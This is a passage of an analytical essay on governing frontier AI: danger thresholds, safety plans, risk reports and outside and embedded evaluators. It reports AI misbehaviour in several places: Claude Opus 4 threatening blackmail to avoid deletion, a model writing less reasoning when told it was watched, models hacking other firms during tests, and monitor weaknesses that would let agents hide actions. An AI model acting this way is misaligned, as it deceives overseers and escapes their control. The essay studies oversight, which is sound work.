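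This has advantages as a shared measure. It is a single number that developers can calculate during training, and it tends to fall smoothly as models improve. OpenAI has published its progress on it over time, despite the commercial sensitivity, and Amodei called the measure a step towards a common standard.

Perplexity is much weaker as a trigger for stopping. The score depends on which text the developer uses, and a model that has seen the text before will do too well on it. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at hacking without making it much better at predicting ordinary prose. A company whose model is just over the limit could also train it to predict the test text slightly worse while keeping its other abilities. Using other evaluations alongside perplexity, as OpenAI recommends, would reduce these problems, but someone would have to decide what to do when the results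 conflict.

It is also unclear how a regulator would use perplexity to set a limit "relative to people". Language models became better than humans at predicting the next word years ago, long before anyone thought they were superintelligent. The regulator would need separate evidence of what a model with a given score could do in the world and whether people could still oversee it.

OpenAI's condition for passing the first threshold is more promising. OpenAI wants developers to show that people can still monitor the model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. This condition addresses the fear that a system will hide its aims, but it is difficult to test because testers would have to know what the monitoring had missed. They could plant known misbehaviour in a model and measure how often monitors caught it, although they would learn less about misbehaviour that a more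 intelligent model devised itself.

Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and they call this a commitment that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make. But there is no test for whether building it would mean losing control, and it may be impossible to confirm that humans have lost control until it is too late to keep the commitment. The statement would be more useful if OpenAI said how much risk of losing control it would accept and who would estimate that risk.

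### Who can move the line

Anyone who can change a danger threshold may do so when a model gets close to it. Under OpenAI's plan, the limits on superintelligence would "evolve" as human capabilities and confidence in safety techniques grew. Thresholds have to change as people learn more, but the companies whose models are approaching one have the strongest incentive to feel confident. A shared standard makes it harder for one company to weaken the rules alone, but companies could still agree to weaken them together. Tech Trenches notes that the proposal has no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body, and Diario TI adds that it has no specific role for government.

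A government agency would be more independent of the companies, but politicians could still influence it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress. An agency under a president with that view could set its thresholds so high that no company would ever have to stop. Legislators could make this harder by requiring the agency to publish its reasons before raising a threshold and forbidding it to raise one while a company is seeking permission to cross it.

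thezvi doubts that the rules Amodei wants for risk reports and testing would have "teeth". He thinks a company determined to game its risk reports could do so, and points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework written for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. Outside evaluators and audits could help to expose such gaps. But they can enforce a stop only if someone has the power to act on what they find, and if the penalty costs the company more than the delay would.

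Some politicians want to replace this approach with a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote. A permanent ban would end the argument about which safeguards are good enough to resume development, but officials enforcing it would still have to set a threshold for which AI is too powerful to control, preferably before anyone builds it.

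## Which safety practices follow if development continues

In his November essay, Amodei asks "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". He thinks the "how" matters enormously when many developers can build powerful AI. But the right practices depend on who is building it, how fast they are going and how close their rivals are, and the phrase "given that it is being built" leaves all of this out. A year-long safety review might be good advice for companies bound by a treaty, but a company with a three-month lead that carried one out would probably see a rival finish first.

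### How much time the builders have

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, despite its title. Each is for a different level of political will, which is roughly how much governments and companies will give up for safety.

| Plan | Who acts | Time gained | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Extensive safety research and slow, controlled development |
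| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | Its own lead of 2 to 9 months | Alignment work, then a hurried handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | Very little | Safety research with limited computing power, and preparation for a handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Attempts to increase political will |

A handoff is the point when people let AI systems take over the work of making later systems safe. It is dangerous if the systems taking over can't be trusted.

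Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one person's judgements, but thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that Greenblatt came second of 413 entries in a 2025 contest to forecast AI progress. If he is roughly right, political will affects the danger more than most technical choices do.

The practices that make sense also differ between plans. Under Plan A, inspectors can keep a company waiting until it answers their questions, so being thorough has little downside. Under Plan C, the company has a few months to spend and must choose when to spend them. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* suggests that a developer in this position should probably accept some risk of losing control early on, so that it has more time to make the handoff safe. A developer with ten years would have much less reason to accept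 that risk. Under Plan D, a few employees must be able to carry out a practice without changing the company's schedule.

Plan B may be harder than it looks. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If that is right, even the shortest version of Plan B would use up the whole American lead, unless the government also slowed China down.

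Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D. This makes sense if governments are unlikely to adopt Plan A, because improving a plan that nobody will use prevents little harm. But political will can change, and on his figures, a campaign with a 1% chance of turning a Plan E world into a Plan A world would reduce the risk by about 0.7 percentage points, which is a large reduction for a campaign so unlikely to succeed.

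### Why the best rules can fail one at a time

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published "The General Theory of Second Best." The paper showed that when the best outcome requires several conditions and one of them can't be met, meeting all the others isn't generally the next best thing, and can be worse than meeting fewer of them. For example, a polluting factory with a monopoly produces less than its customers want, which also keeps the pollution down. Breaking up the monopoly is a good idea if the government taxes pollution, but without the tax it may do more harm than good.

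Slowing down can fail in the same way. Suppose a careful developer and a hasty one are racing to build superintelligence, and each can move quickly or slowly. The numbers are illustrative.

| Choice | Chance the careful one is first | Risk from its system | Risk from the hasty one's system | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go fast | 50% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Both go slowly | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
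| Only the careful one goes slowly | 20% | 10% | 40% | 34% |

If both developers slow down, both systems are safer and the overall risk falls by a third. If only the careful developer slows down, its own system is still safer, but the hasty developer will probably win the race, so the overall risk rises.

A company can still be right to slow down alone. If q is the careful developer's chance of finishing first after slowing, the overall risk is 10q + 40(1 − q), which is below 30 whenever q is above one-third. A developer with a comfortable lead should therefore slow down whatever its rival does. The theory implies only that we should redo the calculation when a condition fails. Companies tend to bring it up when a safety practice is expensive, but the same calculation can justify more caution, such as better security against theft by a rival.

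The example also holds only if slowing down changes who finishes first. A practice that takes little time can't backfire this way, which is a good reason to start with practices that mostly produce information.

Information is also valuable because nobody knows which of the conditions a safety plan depends on will fail, and someone has to notice when one does. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* counts eight such conditions in Google's safety plan of April 2025 and argues that the plan fails if any one of them does. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight would hold is about 43%.

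### Assessing risk before training and internal use

A company should write down the dangers of a new model and its own safeguards against them before it starts training, and again before its staff start using the model. A model can do harm before it is released, and the company planning it knows more about it than anyone else. It is also easier to change a plan than to undo a finished training run.

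In 2026, models broke into other companies' systems while their developers were still testing them, which made the first premise hard to deny. Outsiders sometimes learned of these incidents late. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini AI had hacked three companies in May, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that Amodei wants the law to require assessments at both of these early stages and at release, and to make companies publicly disclose serious incidents.

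An assessment describes how a model could cause a disaster, the evidence on whether it could, and what would prevent the disaster. Before training, the assessors have no finished model to test, so much of their work is examining the company, including whether thieves could copy the model's weights and whether staff would notice if the model misbehaved.

Many companies do some of this voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of twelve developers. All twelve covered safeguards for deployed models, nine covered when or how often to run tests, and eight set conditions for halting development. Anthropic also publishes a report every three to six months that covers its overall risks and reviews its past decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thinks these reports are among the most important parts of the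 policy, but calls the policy as a whole "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at any time.

The law requires less than Amodei wants. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they define and assess dangerous capabilities. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This is useful because the company has to describe a higher level of risk before its model reaches it. A stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required safety protocols before training began, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

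Companies' internal use of their own models is still a weak point. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi repeats a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, that the company's legal compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. So a company could satisfy the regulator and still use a dangerous model to build the next one.

The reports have been useful. thezvi finds that they often reveal things that embarrass the companies or are very alarming. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's, and in one case questioned the method while agreeing that the risk was low. Anthropic's reports are supposed to cover the total risk from a model, even when rivals' models already pose the same risk. This matters because if five companies sold equally dangerous models, each could truthfully report that withdrawing its own would make little difference.

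A risk assessment is useful only to the extent that the company is willing to act on a bad result. A company that has already booked the computing power for a training run will find it easy to decide that the remaining risks are acceptable.

### Testing by outsiders who can block a model

The company earns the revenue from a new model, but most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Even honest managers will therefore tend to read ambiguous test results too favourably, which is the main reason for giving the release decision to someone else. An outside tester without a stake in the model should judge it better. But if the tester can only give advice, the company is most likely to ignore it when the model is most valuable. So the tester, or a regulator who receives the results, needs the power to block the release.

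In June 2026 Amodei compared this to the rules for cars, aeroplanes and drugs. He said the release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic's proposal that month covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending (Quartz, 2026). The draft treaty would prohibit training at a tenth of that size. Under Anthropic's proposal, independent testers would assess risks from biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI that accelerates its own development, and the government could block or delay deployment.

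Amodei's November proposal is a big improvement because it covers internal training and use as well as releases. A power over releases alone would have done nothing about the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test.

Outside testing is already common, but most outside testers lack this power. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Nolan (2026) found in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the government was not publishing its rules. Secrecy might make the tests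 harder to game, but it also leaves the public unable to judge what passing means.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, doesn't add this power either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agrees to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore choose a lenient auditor or evaluator without breaking the accord.

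SB 315, an Illinois law signed in July, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. A compliance audit can establish that a company followed its rules, but not that the rules were good enough. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that signatories of the EU code must already give qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time.

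Someone also has to build the institutions that testing relies on, because a law requiring audits doesn't produce competent auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites".

The tests may be the weakest part. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* discusses a July 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute on tests of whether models secretly work against their users or developers. Many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a man's affair to avoid being deleted, but the researchers had set out to make it commit blackmail and closed off other options until it did. Such an experiment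 can show what a model is capable of, but a regulator can learn little from it about how often the model would do the same in ordinary use.

A regulator with imperfect tests will make many mistakes. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but also fails 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the regulator would block 45 dangerous ones and 95 safe ones, so about two-thirds of its blocks would be wrong. Blocking them all could still be well worth it if one dangerous model would do far more harm than delaying two safe ones. But companies would complain about every safe model blocked, and the regulator would need political support to continue.

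Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to detect. KTVU reports that Meta's Muse model hacked another company while an outside firm, Irregular, was testing the model's cybersecurity abilities. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model access to the internet. Outside testers need to follow the same security rules as the developer.

### Evaluators inside the company

Even a perfect test of a finished model wouldn't reveal whether staff had ignored an earlier warning, whether training had rewarded the model for cheating, or whether the company was following its own policy. The company knows these things and has reasons not to volunteer them. To check its promises, outsiders need access inside the company and the freedom to report what they find. Amodei gives this job to embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

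Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. In October, six people from METR, an outside evaluator, got company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says such evaluators need expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restriction. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

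METR is so far the only organization at this level. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, reviews one chapter of Anthropic's risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI tried a smaller version first. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. They also found a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to get round security restrictions. A test of a finished model could miss this kind of problem. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses in its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received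 a 61-page report and had the right to redact the broad summary released to the public.

On 12 September Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. The agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November fall well short of it. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.
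- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It had proposed a much broader survey.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, and the company limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI is keeping its safety commitments, though that was the main reason to embed evaluators. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed said Altman's promise was being walked back. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations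 at all?"

OpenAI says the terms balance deep access against security and confidentiality. That concern is real, because an evaluator who later joins a rival could take OpenAI's secrets along. OpenAI may also be meeting the White House accord, which requires only an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord sets a lower standard than the pledge. OpenAI's terms also weaken the best example of Amodei's race to the top, because the company adopted Anthropic's idea within weeks but hasn't yet given evaluators the access that makes it useful.

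Anthropic's arrangement has problems too. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks get whole teams of examiners (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Global Security Mag).

Evaluators' independence is another difficulty, since the companies choose them. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, to act as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. The evaluators are right to worry, because a firm that depends on a company for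 other business will hesitate to publish something that could end the relationship. A government could deal with this by choosing the evaluators itself and charging the companies for them.

### Which practices a supporter of a halt should want

Some of these practices would be just as useful if governments stopped frontier AI development, while others would become pointless. A few might even speed up the development of superintelligence.

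| Practice | Relation to the question of whether to build |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Useful either way, because they could help verify a halt |
| Risk assessment before training | Useful either way, because it tells officials about planned runs |
| Power to block training | Useful either way, because a halt would need it |
| Protection of model weights and filters against misuse | Useful either way, because existing models would remain |
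| Alignment checks on new training runs | Matter only if building continues |
| Waiting periods before a model helps build its successor | Matter only if building continues |
| Safety research that makes models more useful | May speed building up |

Embedded evaluators could confirm that a company had stopped training, and officials could check their reports against the company's records of chip use. But the present agreements are too narrow for this. METR's work at OpenAI covers one training run, while verifying a halt would require seeing everything the company did with its computing power. Anthropic's evaluators can't see model architecture, which would matter if a treaty also restricted research on better designs. Supporters of a halt therefore have good reason to argue for wider access now, even while opposing the training that the evaluators will watch.

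If companies must assess risks before training and file the assessments with officials, the government gets advance notice of large runs. A halt would then mean using the blocking power against every run above a certain size. Some people who want a halt already support such measures. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post on the policy blog of Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, welcomed a Senate bill that would make developers disclose information about their systems. It said the bill would help the government understand what was happening and create an institution that officials could build on.

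Existing models would need protection even during a halt, because criminals could still try to misuse them and a rival could steal a model's weights and secretly try to improve the model.

Two practices apply only if development continues: alignment checks on new training runs, and a waiting period before a model helps to build its successor. A halt would leave no new runs to check and no successors to build. Someone who wants a halt can support both practices, but neither is progress towards one.

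Safety research is harder to classify because it can also advance AI development. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to align AI with human wishes. The technique, which uses people's ratings to teach a model which answers are better, also turned erratic text generators into assistants that people would pay for. Goodfire's work at OpenAI could have a similar effect, because it will help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs as well as detect misbehaviour. Good monitoring could also let a company leave agents working unsupervised for longer, including on AI research.

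A technique that speeds up development can be worth having. Suppose it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 16% but bring superintelligence a year closer, and that without it, other safety work during the extra year would cut the risk to 18%. The technique is worth having because 16% is lower than 18%. If it cut the risk only to 19%, the world would be better off without it.

Good safety plans also carry a political risk. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* defends several methods that would add little to the cost of building AI, but warns that having good plans "might provide an excuse for people to call for full speed ahead". It still recommends being honest about the plans. Hiding useful safety research would be a mistake, but researchers can publish how often a method fails along with the method, which makes the method harder to use as an excuse.

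How much such research speeds up development also depends on who sets the pace. Under Plan A, governments decide when developers may take the next step, so a technique that makes models both safer and more useful needn't make that step come sooner. Under Plan D, the company will use whatever helps it go faster, so the same technique could leave the small safety team less time to finish its work.

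## How the two positions strengthen or weaken each other

Asking how to build frontier AI safely can make it easier to build, and demanding a halt can make safety rules harder to win. Each can also have the opposite effect. In an exchange in late 2026, Amodei moves the discussion from whether to build AI to how to build it, and one of his critics moves it back.

### Amodei's three reasons and a question about them

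In his November essay, Amodei recalls people asking him whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, as if building it carried a fixed chance of disaster. He thought this framing was wrong because the risk depends on what builders and governments choose to do. He concluded that there was also a question of how to build AI, in addition to whether to build it.

His premise is true, but it doesn't answer the question he started with. If good choices could cut the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 15%, how AI is built would matter enormously, but someone could still think that nobody should impose a 15% risk on everyone else. Not building it is also one of the choices that determine the risk.

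Amodei ties the importance of how frontier AI is built to the number of developers. But how it is built would matter at least as much with a single developer, whose choices would determine the whole risk. The number of developers mainly affects the question of whether to build it, since one company's refusal achieves less when there are many others. So he is already relying on the argument that someone else will build it anyway.

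He then calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable", but his three reasons (authoritarian states, the benefits, and his confidence that AI can be safe) all concern whether a halt is desirable. His reasons for thinking it infeasible come from an interview, in which he said that rival countries won't stop and that investors with trillions of dollars oppose even mild restrictions.

Someone who thinks a halt would be good but can't happen should want to make it possible, for example by funding research on verification, while someone who thinks a halt would be bad has no reason to. The blogger Scott Alexander described confusion over whether a pause was possible or desirable in *Pause For Thought*, his 2023 overview of a debate. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they couldn't agree on whether a pause was possible, whether it would help, or even what "pause" meant.

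thezvi, whose name is Zvi Mowshowitz, credits Alexander with the request that Amodei say whether he would want an indefinite pause that all the relevant parties joined. If he wouldn't, thezvi wants him to say that his other two reasons are enough. The request tests each of Amodei's reasons by supposing that everyone stops.

| Amodei's reason | What happens to it if everyone stops |
|---|---|
| Authoritarian states must not build AI first | It no longer applies unless someone cheats or the halt ends |
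| The benefits are great | It survives, and its weight depends on how long the halt lasts |
| AI can be built safely | It survives, but it is not a reason to build AI now |

The last reason is weaker than it looks. If developers can do something safely, that removes an objection to doing it but doesn't settle when they should do it. If they need more time to do it safely, that is a reason to wait, and Amodei himself wants more time. His main remaining argument against a joint halt is that it would delay the benefits, so the dispute becomes about what would be lost by waiting.

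He could add a reason that applies only if everyone stops. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose opposes a global pause even if governments could arrange one, because she thinks the world government needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

If asked whether he would support a joint pause, Amodei might reasonably welcome one of two years and oppose an indefinite one. Governments would then know that verification was the main obstacle to a two-year pause, and his critics would know to argue with him about length. Until he answers, a critic who deals with the objection about China doesn't know whether Amodei would change his mind. Supporters of a joint pause have a related complaint about their opponents, who often argue as if the proposal were for America to stop alone.

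### What a question takes for granted

Amodei can move the discussion to how AI should be built without arguing that it should be. The philosopher David Lewis explained how this happens in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), and called it accommodation. If a stranger says that her sister is a pilot, you don't ask her to prove that she has a sister. Her remark makes sense only if she has one, so unless you object, you both carry on as if you had agreed that she does.

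The question "How should we build superintelligence?" also assumes that someone should build it. An expert who replies with a list of tests hasn't said so, but the conversation continues as if that were settled. One such reply does little harm. But if a government asks hundreds of experts which tests a model should pass and they all simply answer, an official could easily conclude that none of them objects to building it.

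It is safer to begin a proposal with "given that companies are building it", because this assumes only a fact that nobody disputes. People go wrong when they infer from this that "it will be built", which a halt would make false. An expert can say in one sentence that they don't endorse that forecast, but people who quote the proposal may leave that sentence out.

Lewis also noticed that the options people treat as possible can change during a conversation. He imagined a politician in trouble who says he must either destroy the evidence or claim that he acted to stop communism. Lewis replies that the politician could put the public interest first for once. The politician's "must" was true only as long as everyone ignored the options that would end his career. A chief executive who calls a halt infeasible may also be ignoring options that are possible but that his investors would hate. Lewis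 thought it was easier to bring a possibility into a conversation than to get rid of it. If so, people who want to discuss a halt have an advantage once someone has mentioned one.

The claim that nobody should build frontier AI can shut down discussion of how companies build it. A critic who believes it may see no point in reading Anthropic's risk reports or asking whether OpenAI's monitoring works. A company's standing with that critic then doesn't depend on how careful it is. Similarly, an executive who has to explain why test agents could reach the internet may avoid the question by talking about the future of humanity.

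But asking what should follow if frontier AI is built can strengthen the case for a halt when nobody has a good answer. "Handoverism" is the view that people should eventually let AI systems take charge. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi looked for a better plan and found only one, which was not to build superintelligence. He discusses a proposal by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI. Under this proposal, people would stay in control by monitoring AI systems and using aligned ones to restrain the rest. Barak thinks this will fail on the present path. It would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one. The lack of a workable plan is a strong reason not to build superintelligence yet, though somebody may still find one.

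Testing can supply reasons for a halt too. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes tests of GPT-6 Astra in which the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told the model that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. Campaigners for a halt can now cite these results, which came from people trying to work out how to build AI safely.

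### Whether advocates say what they want

thezvi asked Amodei to state his real preference. Some campaigners for a halt had already made that demand of their own allies, much more angrily. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour, who signed himself Gabe, published a joint post in 2023 accusing people in AI safety of misleading the public. Many of the people they had talked to thought it would be great if progress towards artificial general intelligence stopped, but considered a halt infeasible. These people asked for milder measures and kept quiet about the halt, so that politicians would take them seriously. Leahy and Gabe call this lying, even when every sentence is true, because it predictably leads listeners to believe something false.

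They also say it makes their own work harder, because officials and journalists tell them that most of the field disagrees with them. The effect could be large. Suppose 600 of 1,000 researchers want a halt, but 500 of those 600 talk in public only about testing. Anyone who counts public statements will find 100 researchers in favour of a halt and conclude that few experts want one.

A commenter replied that it isn't dishonest to campaign for your second choice. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. This is a good reply, but that campaigner would readily give the $20 figure to anyone who asked, while Leahy and Gabe were complaining about people who wouldn't admit their first choice. Another commenter wondered whether most of these people believed in a halt at all. If they didn't, pressing them to confess would mean accusing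 them of deceit when they honestly disagreed.

A reasonable standard would let people campaign for whatever they think can pass, as long as they state their real preference when it matters to the listener's decision. By that standard, Sam Altman did badly before the US Senate in May 2023, because the senators were deciding how to regulate his company and needed to hear about the risk of extinction. As one commenter recalls, a senator quoted Altman's earlier warning that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but then turned to jobs, and Altman talked about jobs too. When the senator asked again about his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

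Holden Karnofsky did much better in *We're Not Ready*, also from 2023. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, and was promoting responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. He also wrote that he would pause AI worldwide if it were up to him, and that he supported scaling policies as a compromise. Readers could therefore judge the compromise without mistaking it for his ideal.

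The standard also applies to people who demand a ban. A group that calls for a permanent ban as a bargaining position, when it would be satisfied with strict inspections, misleads the public about what it wants.

### Whether safety work makes a company look better than it is

By September 2026, company leaders were speaking openly about extinction, and their critics suspected a commercial motive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a target valuation of $2 trillion. "Safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for," the analyst Carolina Milanesi said in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. The Tribune's opinion article *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* welcomed Amodei's call for a slowdown but said it could be an attempt to pre-empt government regulation.

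David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, pointed out that companies can slow down without anyone's approval. He thinks their appeals to government are requests for protection from competition. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports both this argument and Amodei's reply that companies would at least need a waiver from competition law, because the authorities might otherwise treat a joint slowdown as collusion. Sacks is right about one company acting alone, as Anthropic's delay shows, but his point doesn't cover companies that want to slow down together.

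*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives good evidence that the fears are sincere. It cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no ties to companies. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Alexander adds that the company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies.

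Even sincere, competent safety work can help a company build what its safety staff fear, by making the company more attractive to investors, customers and regulators. In August, The Indian Express reports, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models would go off the rails from "very low" to "low". In September Evan Hubinger, who is responsible for making Anthropic's systems safe, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than one in ten. The two statements are compatible, because the rating covers Anthropic's models and Hubinger was talking about everything that anyone might build in ten years. But an investor or minister who sees only the "low" rating could easily take it as a judgement on AI development as a whole.

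A company that is safer deserves some extra trust. The harm comes when people trust it more than its safety work justifies, which is most likely if that work can't change what the company does. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results, so those tests changed what it did. With GPT-6 Astra, the company could say that outsiders had tested the model, although the testers couldn't tell whether it was safe. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's policy since 2025 also allows it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Evaluators can limit the damage by insisting on the right to publish inconclusive results, and by saying that a good rating for one model is no argument for building the next.

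### Whether safety researchers are complicit

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on safety at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Hubinger agreed, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", but stayed. If Coxon is right about the gamble, Hubinger may share the blame for it.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for aid agencies, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a way to think about this. They treat blame for helping with a wrong as a matter of degree. Put simply, it is

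R × (W × C + S).

W is how bad the main wrong is, and C is how much the helper contributes to it. S is how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. R is the helper's responsibility, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing, and knew or should have known it was wrong.

People who disagree about whether anyone should be building frontier AI have to settle that question before they can settle whether its safety researchers are complicit. If building it is permissible, a researcher isn't complicit in a wrong merely by helping, but could still be complicit in a narrower wrong, such as releasing a model that nobody has tested properly.

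If building frontier AI is wrong, R is high for most safety researchers, who are well informed and could easily find other work. C varies a good deal. Someone who protects a model's weights from thieves contributes little to building the next model, while someone who invents a training method that makes models both safer and easier to sell contributes much more. So does someone whose approval the company needs before a release.

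S matters even when the contribution is small, because the formula doesn't multiply S by C. A junior employee who wants superintelligence built as soon as possible may deserve more blame than a senior one who wants to stop it and works there to limit the harm. Outsiders can't observe a person's purpose directly, but they can ask what would make that person leave. If a researcher can't name anything, it is hard to tell them apart from someone who shares the company's aims.

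Lepora and Goodin also think that an act can be complicit and still be right. One of their cases is the camps for Rwandan refugees in 1994, where men who had carried out the genocide controlled much of the food that aid agencies brought, so feeding the refugees also strengthened the killers. Some aid workers left. Those who stayed could admit they were helping the killers and still argue that leaving would be worse. A safety researcher can make the same kind of argument, but it depends on how much good the work does.

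Zvi takes a similar view in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He thinks building something that might kill everyone is wrong in principle, and that someone might still do it after weighing the pros and cons but shouldn't pretend it isn't wrong. He rejects Alexander's comparison between working on frontier AI and paying to use it. Lepora and Goodin's factors support him on this, because one customer contributes far less than one engineer.

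Coxon and Hubinger may have achieved more together than either would have alone. Coxon's resignation brought the risk to public attention, and Hubinger, who was still doing the job, could confirm it, which made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. Amodei published his first essay on pacing within days. Other things, including the attack on Hugging Face, were pushing him in the same direction, so nobody can say how much difference Coxon and Hubinger made.

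### Whether calls to stop damage the fallback

One of Alexander's worries in *Against SURA*, a post from autumn 2026, is that if every safety researcher followed Coxon, the companies might carry on without them. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", is his name for the view that safety-minded companies, employees and countries should stop regardless of what their rivals do.

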